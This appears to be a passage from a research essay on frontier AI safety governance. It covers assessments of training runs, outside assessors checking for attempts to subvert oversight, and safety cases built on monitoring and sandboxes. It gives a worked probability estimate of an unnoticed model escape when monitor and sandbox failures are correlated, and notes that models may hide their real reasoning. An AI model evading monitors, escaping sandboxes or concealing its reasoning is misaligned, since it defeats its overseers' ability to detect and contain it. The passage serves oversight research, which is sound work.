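Current rules mostly treat the model as the unit of assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models as defined by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and "general-purpose models with systemic risk" under the EU AI Act. Its risk assessments apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. A failed model that OpenAI never deploys may fall outside the assessment, even though it is some of the best evidence about the next run of the same training recipe.

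OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, also bases its thresholds on a model's capabilities. At the highest level, Critical, it requires safeguards during development as well as before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

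Other documents call for assessments with a wider scope. Anthropic's current policy calls for Risk Reports that give an overall picture every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Testing at several times can catch a fault as it develops, but all the tests may still concern one training run.

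Outside assessors have started to look at training itself. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements in detail. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using samples of its checkpoints, training records and monitoring data, which can establish a good deal about that one run.

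Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will assess four claims. Three concern how models behave and whether it can be detected: that strong tests don't elicit attempts to subvert oversight, that models haven't made such attempts during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The fourth, that training did not incentivise subversion, comes closest to a claim about the training recipe.

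Records of one training run can't fully settle whether the rewards favor subversion, because another run might exploit a loophole that this one never found. An assessor could test the rewards directly by writing examples of subversion and checking whether the graders score any of them highly. This would give evidence about every run that uses those graders, without retraining.

### Safety cases before the outcome is known

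*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used such arguments in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to a system's development, including its design, training and fine-tuning.

An audit of a trained model can support a case for deploying that model. A case for training has to be made before anyone knows what the run will produce, so it can't rest on an audit of the result and has to cover any model the run might produce.

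OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

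Some of the proposed evidence concerns the training recipe. The guidelines, as summarised in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, include reviews of the training data, changes to the graders so that they penalise cheating, and analysis of earlier runs. In August, OpenAI had already kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence about alignment from smaller runs, as part of the response to the Hugging Face incident set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Small runs take little enough compute to repeat with several seeds, but they can't reveal faults that appear only in larger models.

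The rest of the evidence concerns safeguards that should work even if the model turns out badly. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training because alignment is less certain then. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the system. The guidelines also call for automatic pauses when a monitor raises a serious alarm. With these safeguards, the developer has to show only that an unsound model would be noticed or contained, not that the run will produce a sound one.

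This is a sensible way around the problem of having only one run, but it adds another independence assumption. Suppose 20% of runs produce a model that tries to escape, the monitor misses 5% of attempts, and the sandbox fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 10,000 runs. But a model capable enough to fool the monitor may also be good at breaking sandboxes. If the sandbox fails in half of the cases that the monitor misses, the chance rises to one in 200.

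How hard a model is to contain depends largely on its capabilities, and broad capability seems easier to predict before a training run than behavior. OpenAI's latest proposal relies on this. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to show sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be one of the common benchmarks.

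Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the spread in loss between Kim and colleagues' small models means their perplexity differed by only about 0.8%. If large models are similar, a developer could predict quite accurately which side of a perplexity threshold a run would land on. How well a model can be monitored is harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues found that overall loss can hide whether a run has a particular skill, and it might also hide differences in how readily a model writes down its real reasoning. Nobody appears to have measured those differences across seeds.
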